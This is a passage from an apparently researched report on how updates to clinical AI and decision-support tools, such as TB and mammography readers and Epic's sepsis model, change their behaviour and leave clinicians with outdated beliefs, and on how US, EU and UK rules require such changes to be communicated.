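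Some beliefs about a product remain accurate after an update. Patients who have had TB before often have scarred lungs, and both the old and new versions of all three products ranked them less accurately than other patients. With INSIGHT CXR, AUROC for these patients rose from 0.67 to 0.73 but was still below the 0.81 for everyone else. A clinician who had learned to be careful with the AI's results for these patients could have stayed careful after the update.

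In Dhaka, CAD4TB version 6 did worse on patients referred by public clinics than on people who came without a referral, as did both versions of qXR and the radiologists. CAD4TB version 7 did no worse on the public-clinic patients, though there were only 231 of them. A doctor who kept overriding CAD4TB for these patients after the update might have been relying on it too little.

### Mammograms with the same average and different errors

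In breast screening, average results can stay stable between software versions while the results for many individual patients change. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 of Transpara on 117,709 examinations from Norway's national screening programme. The software gives each examination a score from 1 to 10, where 10 means a high risk of cancer. Screening had found 737 cancers in these examinations. Another 200 women had interval cancers, diagnosed between screening rounds and within two years of an examination that had not led to a diagnosis.

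The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. AUROC for both kinds of cancer combined rose from 0.908 to 0.928.

Overall, the top score of 10 meant about the same thing in both versions, unlike the scores for TB. Each version gave a 10 to slightly more than a tenth of all examinations, and screening found cancer in about one in 18 of the women given that score. A radiologist's sense of how alarming a 10 is would still have been accurate after the update, but the new version did not always give a 10 to the same women.

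| Which version gave the top score | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 631 | 66 |
| Only version 1.7 | 11 | 24 |
| Only version 2.1 | 58 | 23 |
| Neither | 37 | 87 |

The old version gave 90 interval cancers the top score of 10. The new version gave 24 of these (27%) a lower score, but it gave a 10 to 23 interval cancers that the old version had scored lower, so the total only fell to 89. If a score of 10 counts as the right answer, the compatibility score is 0.98 for cancers found at screening but only 0.73 for interval cancers.

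In 20 of the 24 cases that lost the top score of 10, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal. A warning from the AI could have added most for these women, but not every warning would have helped. A tenth of all women get a 10, so some who later develop cancer will get one by chance. Larsen and colleagues did not check whether the software had marked the place where the cancer later appeared.

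The changes would matter to a service that uses the score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. In a large Swedish trial that used version 1.7, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. If a service applied that protocol to the Norwegian patients, the update would move 24 of the women with interval cancers from two readers to one, and 23 from one reader to two. The number of examinations with two readers would rise by only about 5%, so it would be hard to tell from the workload that the update had changed which patients got two readers.

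The new version also gave its top score to more of the radiologists' false alarms. Norwegian radiologists had called back 3,071 women who turned out not to have cancer. Version 1.7 gave the top score to 774 of them and version 2.1 to 963. A radiologist unsure whether to call one of these women back would therefore see a top score more often with the new version. The study could not show whether this would lead to more unnecessary tests, because no radiologist in it used either version to read mammograms.

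Larsen and colleagues cite one earlier comparison of successive versions of a mammography product. In *Keeping AI on track* (European Journal of Radiology, 2025), Taib, James and colleagues tested two versions of Lunit's INSIGHT MMG on 600 cases from PERFORMS, a scheme that tests the people who read mammograms for Britain's screening programme. The old version had an AUROC of 0.93 and a specificity of 87.4%, and the new one had an AUROC of 0.94 and a specificity of 88.2%. Neither version was significantly better at finding cancers.

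These results are reassuring about the product's overall quality, but stable averages do not show whether both versions get the same cases right. The old version raised false alarms on 12.6% of the cancer-free cases and the new one on 11.8%. The new version's false alarms could all be on cases that the old one also got wrong, or they could all be new. A radiologist who had learned which harmless shadows the software tends to mark could still use that knowledge if the cases were the same, but would have to start again if they were all new. The testers could check this with the case-by-case results they already have.

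### When an update adds a new kind of finding

An update can also change which findings a tool reports. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, the Moscow study from the first section, follows Celsus Mammography through five versions. Version 0.16 added fibrocystic changes, which are benign lumps and cysts. Version 0.17 added inverted nipples and thickened skin, both possible signs of cancer, and began to report which quarter of the breast a finding was in.

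Updates like these change what a missing mark means. Before version 0.17, the software did not report thickened skin, so a missing mark was no evidence about the skin. From version 0.17 on, it is weak evidence that the skin is normal. A radiologist who doesn't know about the new function would probably notice it the first time the software marks thickened skin. She may find it harder to judge how strongly a missing mark suggests normal skin, because she has no experience of how often the new function misses thickened skin.

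The Moscow testers checked the accuracy of each major version on a set of 100 mammograms, half of them with signs of disease. From version 0.16 to 0.17, AUROC rose from 0.91 to 0.94 and sensitivity from 0.84 to 0.92, but specificity fell from 0.86 to 0.78, equivalent to 11 false alarms instead of seven on the 50 mammograms without signs of disease. In version 0.18, specificity rose to 0.93 and sensitivity dropped to 0.85. A radiologist who used all three versions would have worked with a tool that became more likely to flag a mammogram and then less likely, within little more than a year.

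The evidence for this swing is weak, since a difference of four women in 50 could easily be chance. The testers also picked the best threshold for each version after seeing the results, so part of the swing may come from the choice of thresholds.

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports 8,406 responses from 33 radiologists to the tool's output. The radiologists agreed with the software 79.2% of the time. The paper does not break the responses down by version, so readers cannot tell from it whether agreement fell after an update and then recovered.

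An expert scored samples of the software's output every month. Scores were lower in months 15 and 16, which the researchers attributed to a change of expert in month 15. However, the developer also installed version 0.17 that month, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. A hospital can measure the effect of an update more clearly if the same person does the scoring before and after it.

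### When the scanner changes and the AI does not

A change upstream of the AI can have as large an effect as a new version of the AI. The clearest case comes from Scotland. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a product called Mia on 55,916 screening examinations from the Grampian region, which used five mammography machines of the same model. The test used stored images, so no woman came back for further tests because of the AI.

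With the developer's standard threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The developer then set a threshold for this site. The researchers plotted the recall rate over time and found that it jumped on four of the machines, on different dates. The AI had not changed, but image metadata showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the mammography machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards, roughly three times as high.

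The radiologists' performance hardly changed after the upgrade. The first reader's sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity from 95.1% to 95.6%. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in the images as hardly visible to the human eye. If the service had been using Mia at the time, its radiologists would have seen three times as many women flagged, with no visible explanation in the images.

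Radiologists would also have had to keep track of which machine took each image. The researchers estimate that one machine got the upgrade in September 2016 and the next in February 2019. For nearly two and a half years, the same score from the same AI had a different meaning on one machine than on the other four. A radiologist reading images from all five would have found it very hard to learn when to expect false alarms from Mia.

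To correct this, the developer chose a separate threshold for each version of the machine's software, 0.2712 before the upgrade and 0.4319 after it, to make sensitivity and specificity as nearly equal as possible. On 45,444 examinations not used to choose the thresholds, the recall rate fell to 13.0%, from 48.3% with the standard threshold, and Mia found 277 of 303 cancers instead of 298. The first radiologist had found 261, with a recall rate of 5.4%.

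A single screening service would struggle to set a new threshold quickly after an upgrade. The threshold for the upgraded machines was set using 6,341 examinations, including 97 cancers, and the researchers had to add extra cancers because too few had accumulated since the upgrade. Grampian's service examined about 18,600 women a year and found cancer in eight of every 1,000, so it would need about eight months to find 97, and until then its threshold would not suit its machines. It could act sooner by adjusting the threshold until the recall rate returned to its old level, which requires no cancer diagnoses, but it would not know how many cancers the new threshold missed.

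An upgrade that radiologists can barely see can greatly affect the AI because AI products usually receive images that the mammography machine has already processed for human readers, for example by sharpening edges or adjusting contrast. When a manufacturer improves this processing for radiologists, it can therefore also change the AI's input. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest training AI on the unprocessed images, which change less, but hospitals rarely keep them.

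The audit of 498 mammography systems in the United Kingdom found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. In one group of 26 machines, some versions stayed in use for ten years and others for only one or two. Manufacturers' release notes list changes such as a higher X-ray dose for small breasts and a different brightness for implants. The audit did not run any AI on the images, so it shows how often a problem like Scotland's could arise rather than how often one does. According to the audit, hospitals sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade that turns out badly.

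An update may make an AI tool's output depend more on the imaging equipment. Nzimande and colleagues calculated the CAD4TB threshold needed for 90% sensitivity on five X-ray systems. With version 6, the threshold was between 51 and 54 on every system, so a programme could replace its X-ray machine without changing the threshold. With version 7, it ranged from 7 to 39. Staff who had learned from version 6 that the machine didn't matter would have been wrong after the update, even if they had carefully chosen a new threshold for all machines.

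The same study found a similar change for patients with and without HIV, whose thresholds were 52 and 50 in version 6 and 29 and 9 in version 7. Part of the wider spread arises because version 7 spreads patients' scores about twice as widely as version 6. Some of it is probably chance, since one of the X-ray machines had only 17 patients with TB. But doubling the scale would widen a range of three points only to six, and the range across the machines was 32.

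Changes to the data an AI tool receives don't always make it less accurate. Shear wave elastography is a kind of ultrasound that measures how stiff a lump is from how fast waves travel through it. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained several models to recognise breast cancer from such measurements in 1,288 patients. They tested the models on 385 other patients, whose lumps doctors had measured with both the old imaging software and an updated version. The updated version could register higher wave speeds, and the average first reading rose from 2.95 to 4.80 metres per second.

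| Model | AUROC with old imaging software | AUROC with updated imaging software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

Two of the three models improved and one got worse, although the patients and the upgrade were the same for all three. The evidence for the decline (*p* = 0.045) is weaker than for the improvements (*p* < 0.001 for each). These were research models, not commercial products, but even a complete description of the upgrade would not have let a hospital predict the result, because the result depended on how each model used the measurements. Even the two models that improved might have needed new thresholds, since AUROC is unaffected by changes of scale.

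A hospital could use this study's design to check an upgrade before relying on it. Measuring the same patients with both versions of the imaging software shows how the AI's output changes. This is easy with ultrasound, which is harmless to repeat, but a second mammogram would expose a woman to more radiation. If hospitals kept the unprocessed mammograms, they could process each one with the old and new software and run the AI on both images. They could then count the women whose results changed, before any radiologist had to work with the upgraded machine.

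## Records of deployed systems whose behaviour changed in use

Hospitals sometimes replace or switch off a decision tool while clinicians are relying on it, and at least one hospital found out only years later that an alert had stopped working properly. Records of these events usually describe what happened to the software or its alerts but seldom what staff believed about the tool, so readers nearly always have to infer that an outdated belief led to a worse decision.

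### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can trigger an alert. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of this first version on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but they found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one in five patients, and a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the stay. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*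 in Becker's Hospital Review.

Much of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted.

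A later Michigan study of 77,000 adults showed that the model's accuracy depended on when its predictions were made. The model correctly identified the higher-risk patient 87% of the time when predictions from the whole hospital stay counted, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The figure fell to 53%, little better than chance, when only predictions made before a blood culture order counted (Mirugwe, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, 2026). Clinicians who used version 1 therefore had good reason to conclude that most alerts were false and that many of the true ones confirmed what they already suspected.

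### A new model behind the same alert

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it began developing a replacement in February 2021, four months before the critical study appeared. It released version 2 in 2022. Version 1 added up weighted risk factors, whereas version 2 combines many decision trees. Epic trained version 2 to predict sepsis under a different definition, Sepsis-3, which requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection. Hospitals could also train the new model on their own patients' records.

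Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared versions 1 and 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Each system had switched its alerts to version 2 but kept version 1 running in the background, so both versions scored the same patients. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. At thresholds that caught 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

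The health systems changed only which model triggered the alerts and left the rest of the clinical workflow the same. This closely resembles the case in the first section, where a product's underlying model changes but the screen does not. The article does not report what the clinicians were told.

Version 2 was better on every measure the researchers used, but some of what staff had learned from version 1 no longer applied. The scores themselves had changed meaning. Studies of version 1 used an alert threshold of 6. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of version 2, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The best threshold also depended on where the hospital was:

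| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that catches 60% of sepsis patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A score of 10 would have triggered an alert under version 1 but is below all four thresholds for version 2. Michigan and Emory both use version 2, but a score of 30 is well above the threshold in Michigan and below it at Emory, so a doctor who moved between them would have to relearn the scale.

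The last row of the table shows a limitation of version 2. Its predictions are unreliable in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and Epic advises excluding them, though this exclusion did not apply to version 1. In Michigan, nearly a third of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that hour, without a blood count. A nurse who takes some comfort from the lack of an alert on a new arrival would therefore be relying on scores that Epic discounts. It is unclear whether version 1 was any better for these patients, because Wong and colleagues excluded them from the results for both versions.

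The timing of alerts had also changed. Among patients whom version 2 correctly flagged, the typical alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). The belief that an alert only repeats what the doctor already suspects was therefore much less accurate than before, though it may still have been partly right. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), the AUROC of version 2 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only predictions made before the first lactate order counted.

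Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, after training it on local records. Its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions of sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 visits involved sepsis, but only 2,366 did under a definition based on the one that US hospitals use for official quality reporting. A nurse who judges alerts by the reporting definition could dismiss an alert as false even though it is correct under Sepsis-3.

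The compatibility score assumes that both versions share the same definition of a correct answer, but Epic's update changed that definition. A developer could still compute the score by applying one definition to both versions, though a case that looks like a new error under the old definition might be a correction under the new one.

### Whether distrust of version 1 carried over

People learn to ignore an alert that repeatedly gives false alarms. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital whose sepsis alert came from another supplier and followed fixed rules. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Of the 67 trainees who gave reasons for finding the alert or its companion tool unhelpful, 50 said it fired for patients who did not have sepsis, and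 46 said it fired for patients already receiving treatment. Only 92 of the hospital's 673 trainees answered the survey, and those annoyed by the alert may have been more likely to respond.

Version 1 of Epic's model would have invited the same complaints. If a hospital then puts a better model behind the same pop-up, a doctor who has learned to close it may keep closing it. The learning formula from the experiments gives an idea of how long this could last. Suppose a nurse has learned from 100 alerts that one in ten is right. After the update, one in five is right, and she will start taking alerts seriously once her estimate reaches 15%. An ideal learner would need to see the outcomes of about 100 more alerts. But if she investigates only one alert in five because she distrusts them, it will take about 500 alerts for her to see that many outcomes.

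However, clinicians who believe that most alerts are false are still right. Even at the best of the four health systems, about three in four patients flagged by version 2 did not have sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, no more than half of the model's flags were correct at any threshold. Only the clinicians' estimate of how often an alert is correct is out of date.

She may also see less improvement than the published accuracy figures suggest. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the general form of version 2, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays. Counting each patient once, they found an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they checked every hour whether the latest predictions correctly warned of sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. It dropped to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours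 after each one, as some hospitals do to reduce interruptions. With muting, an early false alert could suppress a later true one.

Doctors deal with alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are probably closer to their experience. Some may have tried version 2, found it little better and kept ignoring it for reasons unrelated to version 1. A study could separate the two explanations by comparing how staff who had used version 1 and newcomers who had used only version 2 respond to the same alerts at the same hospital. No such study seems to have been published.

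Wong and colleagues provide weak evidence about whether clinicians responded differently to alerts after the switch. The share of patients counted as having sepsis stayed about the same at all four health systems. Patients could be counted only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so a large rise in treatment would probably have increased that share. The lack of an increase is equally consistent with staff responding to alerts as they had before and with staff already treating most of the right patients. The figure also cannot show whether staff had started treating the same patients sooner. The study did not measure deaths or other outcomes, so it does not show whether the update helped or harmed patients.

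Version 1's reputation has also lasted in print. Responding to a critical review, Epic told Vaidya, a healthcare journalist, that most of the studies in it covered the company's first-generation models. Mirugwe's October 2026 article describes the failures of "the Epic Sepsis Model" without mentioning that a second version exists. A doctor who read it at a hospital with version 2 could easily form outdated beliefs about the tool, even if she had never used version 1.

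In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Clinicians who change jobs could encounter either version, and the older studies still fairly describe version 1.

### A sepsis alert switched off when the patients changed

The University of Michigan paused alerts from version 1 of the sepsis model in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19 was hospitalised. Nurses had reported too many alerts, although the software had not changed. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' reports against alert data.

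Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first local case of COVID-19 to 21% three weeks after it. Part of the rise came from hospitals having fewer patients. They had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, and the total number of patients fell by 35%. If the number of alerts had stayed the same, this fall alone would have raised the share to about 14%. But the number of alerts also rose, from 953 a day to 1,363.

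This was dataset shift, or at least looked like it to ward staff. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis, so the extra alerts may have been correct. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection, so a correct alert could still prompt the wrong treatment. A nurse's belief about how often the model was right might have stayed accurate through the pandemic while her belief about how to respond to an alert became outdated.

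In this case users raised the warning, and the hospital acted within weeks. They didn't need to understand the model to notice that twice as many of their patients were setting off alerts. A hospital can pause an alert without diagnosing the fault, but turning it back on is harder because the hospital must decide whether the tool is again behaving as staff expect. Michigan evidently resumed using version 1 at some point, because it was still generating the hospital's alerts when version 2 replaced it in 2024. The records do not link the pause to any patient harm.

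### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Missing alerts attract much less attention. In 2016, Wright and colleagues described four malfunctions in the decision-support software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The software applied fixed rules that people had written rather than a learned model, but its users relied on it much as they would on an AI tool.

One rule reminded doctors to order thyroid tests for patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid, for at least a year. Someone changed the drug's internal identification number in another system, and nobody updated the rule. It kept working for patients whose records contained the old number but failed for those who started the drug after the change. New patients would not have qualified for a reminder until they had taken the drug for a year, so the alerts would have dwindled instead of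 stopping all at once.

ThinkReliability, a consultancy that later analysed the case, dates the failure from 2009 to February 2013, when the hospital noticed and fixed it. The fault was discovered by accident when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration of the software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*. The researchers then examined the hospital's other alerts and found three more faults. A reminder to screen children for lead had stopped after someone edited its rule by mistake. An upgrade of the record system had set off many spurious alerts, and a technical problem in another system had caused the fourth malfunction.

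No one knew about the amiodarone failure, so no one could have warned the doctors. A doctor who trusted the reminder would have taken its absence to mean that no test was due. She might still have ordered one, so a missed reminder did not necessarily mean a missed test. But doctors who had stopped keeping track themselves because the software did it for them were relying on a rule that no longer covered their newer patients.

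Such faults appear to be common. Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software. Of these, 93% had experienced such a malfunction, and 65% experienced at least one a year on average. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* lists software updates among the causes and warns that these weaknesses often stay hidden. The officers could report only the malfunctions they knew about, so a survey would have missed the amiodarone fault during the more than three years it went undetected.

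*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine further cases at various organisations, all concerning how a patient takes a drug, for example by mouth or on the skin. Some faults produced false alerts, and others suppressed alerts that should have appeared. A common cause was a rule that included forms of a drug that do not act on the whole body. Such a rule could treat a skin cream like a tablet.

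Staff tend to notice false alerts first. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for hospital admissions that also fired when an outpatient doctor opened a patient's record, so the doctor could see that something was wrong.

A failure in an AI model may be even harder to notice than one in a rule, because the model can still produce a score when some of its data go missing. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of the Epic model treated a blank entry for oxygen delivery as "room air" (no extra oxygen), which is sensible when staff leave the entry blank for healthy patients. If an upgrade of the record system stopped sending the entry altogether, the model would treat patients on oxygen as if they were breathing room air, and their scores would probably fall. The scores would still arrive every 15 minutes, so a doctor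 who checked that the tool was running would see nothing unusual. Dutta and colleagues did not observe such a failure, and they found no decline in performance during their study, which lasted less than six months.

### Tools built on a hosted language model

A clinical tool that runs on another company's language model can change in the same way as Epic's alert, with a new model behind an identical screen, but the change is harder to trace. The four health systems knew when they had switched and kept the old model running for comparison. A hospital that buys a note-writing tool may be unable to do either, because the model runs on the model supplier's computers and the supplier can withdraw old versions. The clinician learns of the change only if the supplier tells the company that sells the tool, that company tells the hospital, and the hospital tells the clinician.

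Published accounts may also give too little detail to connect what users noticed with a particular change. The Stanford physicians, for example, noticed more formal notes, which could result from a new model, a new template or different instructions to the same model. The tests of language-model upgrades described earlier make it likely that replacing a model changes which errors occur, but they cannot show how often this happens in clinics or whether it has harmed patients.

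A clinician could end up checking for the wrong mistakes. Suppose a user of the psychiatric scribe has learned to look for invented findings. If a replacement model invented fewer findings but left out more, she could read every draft as carefully as before and still approve notes with symptoms missing. Finding fewer inventions might also persuade her that the notes had improved.

### The Therac-25 radiation machine

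The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). The manufacturer had based its confidence in the machine on an earlier model.

The Therac-25's manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused software from earlier models. The previous machine, the Therac-20, also had independent circuits and mechanical locks that could stop an unsafe beam. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The Therac-20 had related software faults, but its hardware had prevented them from injuring anyone. The Therac-20's good record therefore reflected its software and hardware together, and was little evidence of how safe the software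 would be with less hardware protection.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. In 1985, a patient in Georgia told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was impossible. AECL's engineers gave the hospital's physicist a similar answer a few days later.

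An update then added to the false confidence. After an overdose in Ontario in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified its machines and told users that the machines were now safer. A modified machine at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a patient that December. When the hospital asked AECL about it, the company replied that an overdose was impossible and that no other incidents had occurred. The hospital had a second overdose in January 1987.

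The Therac-25 was not an AI tool, and most of the misplaced confidence that Leveson and Turner document was the manufacturer's. They also warn against attributing such accidents to a single cause. But the case shows that a notice of an improvement can mislead users when the repair it describes was made to the wrong part. The staff at Yakima had no reason to suspect the software, and the manufacturer, which was best placed to correct them, did not suspect it either.

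### Why incident reports rarely record a belief

None of these cases documents a patient harmed because a clinician misunderstood an update to an AI tool. This is weak evidence that such harm doesn't happen, because incident investigators usually look for malfunctions.

A fairly close example comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* draws on hospitals' investigations of serious problems. One clinician had changed a setting so that only abnormal test results would produce a notification. The system had no cut-off for abnormal results on one laboratory test, so it sent no notification and the clinician missed an abnormal result. The clinician presumably believed that no notification meant no abnormal results, which would have been wrong for this test from the day the setting changed.

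The software was an ordinary notification system, and the clinician had made the change personally. Even so, it is a recorded case of a person missing something because a change to a tool altered what the absence of a notification meant. The study classifies it as a technical problem, alongside a broken printer and an upgrade that lost patients' recall appointments. That classification helps an engineer fix the fault, but readers have to infer the clinician's belief from what happened.

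Legal analysis leaves a similar gap. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, which examines patient harm from decision-support software, divides malfunctions into errors that the screen design makes more likely and errors in the system itself. The mistake in the readmission example doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it comes from what the doctor learned about the old version.

Recall records are also a poor source of evidence, because regulators and manufacturers recall a device when something is wrong with it. An update that made a tool more accurate would be unlikely to prompt a recall, even if it left some doctors making worse decisions. According to Mirugwe, 60 of the 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by November 2024 had been recalled, mostly for diagnostic errors.

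Suppose the readmission doctor sends an elderly patient home without extra support, and he returns a week later, seriously ill. An incident report might record his age, his treatment and the tool's low risk score. To connect the outcome to the update, an investigator would have to know that the software had changed, run the old version on the same record and find that it would have given the right answer. The investigator would then have to ask the doctor why she hadn't checked. By then the doctor would know the outcome, which could affect her memory of what she had believed. She might also be reluctant to say that she had simply trusted the software.

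Even this would depend on somebody filing a report. Readmissions are common, and the doctor may never hear about this one. Under-reliance would be even harder to find, because a doctor who overrides a tool that has become reliable appears to be exercising her own judgement. If the patient does badly, the report may not mention the tool.

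## Telling clinicians what changed: rules, methods and their limits

In the readmission example, a one-sentence warning that the new version makes all its errors on elderly patients could have prevented most of the harm. The developer could have found this out before release, and the hospital could have passed it on. Whether anyone has to do so depends on the country, and a notice that meets the rules may still contain nothing a doctor can use.

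### What the rules require

Regulators wrote most device rules for products that stay the same after approval. A manufacturer that makes a significant change must seek a new assessment, which suits a hip implant better than software that its developer might retrain several times a year. The main remedy is a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how far they may go and how it will test them. The regulator approves the plan along with the product, and updates that stay within the plan need no new application. The US, Canadian and British regulators announced five joint principles for such plans in 2023, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *AI In Healthcare Resource Center*.

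Congress wrote these plans into American law in December 2022. The law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) require labelling needed to use a device safely as it changes, and a notification if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan. In its final guidance on AI devices, from December 2024, the FDA recommends that manufacturers warn users from the start that updates may change the tool's performance, inputs or use. After an update, the labelling should describe what changed and how the tool now performs, and the manufacturer should explain how users will be told. These recommendations are not legally binding. The guidance also discusses "re-training" in detail, but only of the model, not of its users.

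In the European Union, a manufacturer must tell its notified body, the organisation that certified the device, about substantial changes it plans. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, unless the system keeps learning after sale and the provider specified the changes at the first assessment. The instructions for use must list these changes and describe the tool's accuracy and limitations, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. The Act's duties, as adopted, would apply to medical devices from August 2027, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them.

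UK law does not yet provide for change control plans, although the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) supports their use. In September 2026, a National Commission that the agency set up published 44 recommendations on AI in healthcare. The Commission argued that models need regular updating to stay safe and that the current framework makes this hard, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. It wants the MHRA to authorise changes in advance. It also wants contracts to divide responsibilities between manufacturer and hospital, so that frontline staff don't carry them all after deployment.

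The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October. The MHRA promised draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes, and a timetable for the rest is due by spring 2027, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). The draft did not seem to be out by early December. The recommendations could give clinicians better information about AI tools and stronger training, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026).

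| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears of a change | FDA, unless an approved plan covers it; users through labelling | Notified body, if the change is substantial; users through the instructions | Assessing body, if the change is significant; no settled rule for users |
| What users learn | Recommended: what changed and current performance | Planned changes, accuracy and limitations | Not yet settled |
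| Must users retrain after an update? | No general rule | Overseers need suitable training, but no rule ties it to updates | No general rule |
| Must anyone retest clinician and tool together? | No general rule | No general rule | No general rule |

The Commission came closest to addressing the question in the last row when it recommended MHRA guidance on human factors in design and testing. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), from England's patient-safety investigator, HSSIB, discusses this recommendation. *Sharp focus* (Harvey, 2026) points out that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving more of their oversight from approval to real-world use, so the rules will probably keep changing.

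EU and UK manufacturers must also send users a safety notice when they correct a dangerous fault. An update that only makes a tool more accurate would not normally require a notice, so the readmission doctor might not get one when her tool improves.

### What an approved plan would catch

A change control plan protects clinicians only if it includes the right tests. Suppose the readmission tool's plan allows any update that doesn't lower overall accuracy. The harmful update passes, because overall accuracy rises from 95% to 98%. A rule that accuracy can't fall by more than two percentage points in any age group would block the update, because accuracy on elderly patients drops from 100% to 90%.

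Even the stricter plan allows small declines to add up. Five updates that each lowered performance for elderly patients by 1.5 points would all pass, and together they would lower it by 7.5. Delegates at a workshop in February 2026 strongly agreed that regulators need to consider such cumulative change, according to MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*. They wanted manufacturers to track successive updates and define how much total change requires a new assessment. They also saw small interface changes, such as moving a decimal point, as a possible risk.

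The delegates discussed a tool that summarises patient notes with a language model. They expected that replacing the underlying model would usually fall outside a plan, but that small changes to the prompt could often stay within it. They may be too relaxed about prompt changes, because the Gemini upgrade described earlier introduced more than twice as many errors with one prompt as with another.

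Some tools fall outside these rules. HTN reports that the MHRA has confirmed that some products intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not regulated as medical devices. In these products, a supplier can most easily replace the model without changing what clinicians see on screen. A hospital that wants to be told about such a change would have to require this in its contract.

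### Why an explanation of the new version isn't enough

Many AI tools are designed to explain their predictions, for example by listing the features that mattered most. Hatherley argues that such explanations can't solve update opacity, because each describes only the current version. They address what he calls inference opacity, where even experts cannot say why a single version gives the output it does.

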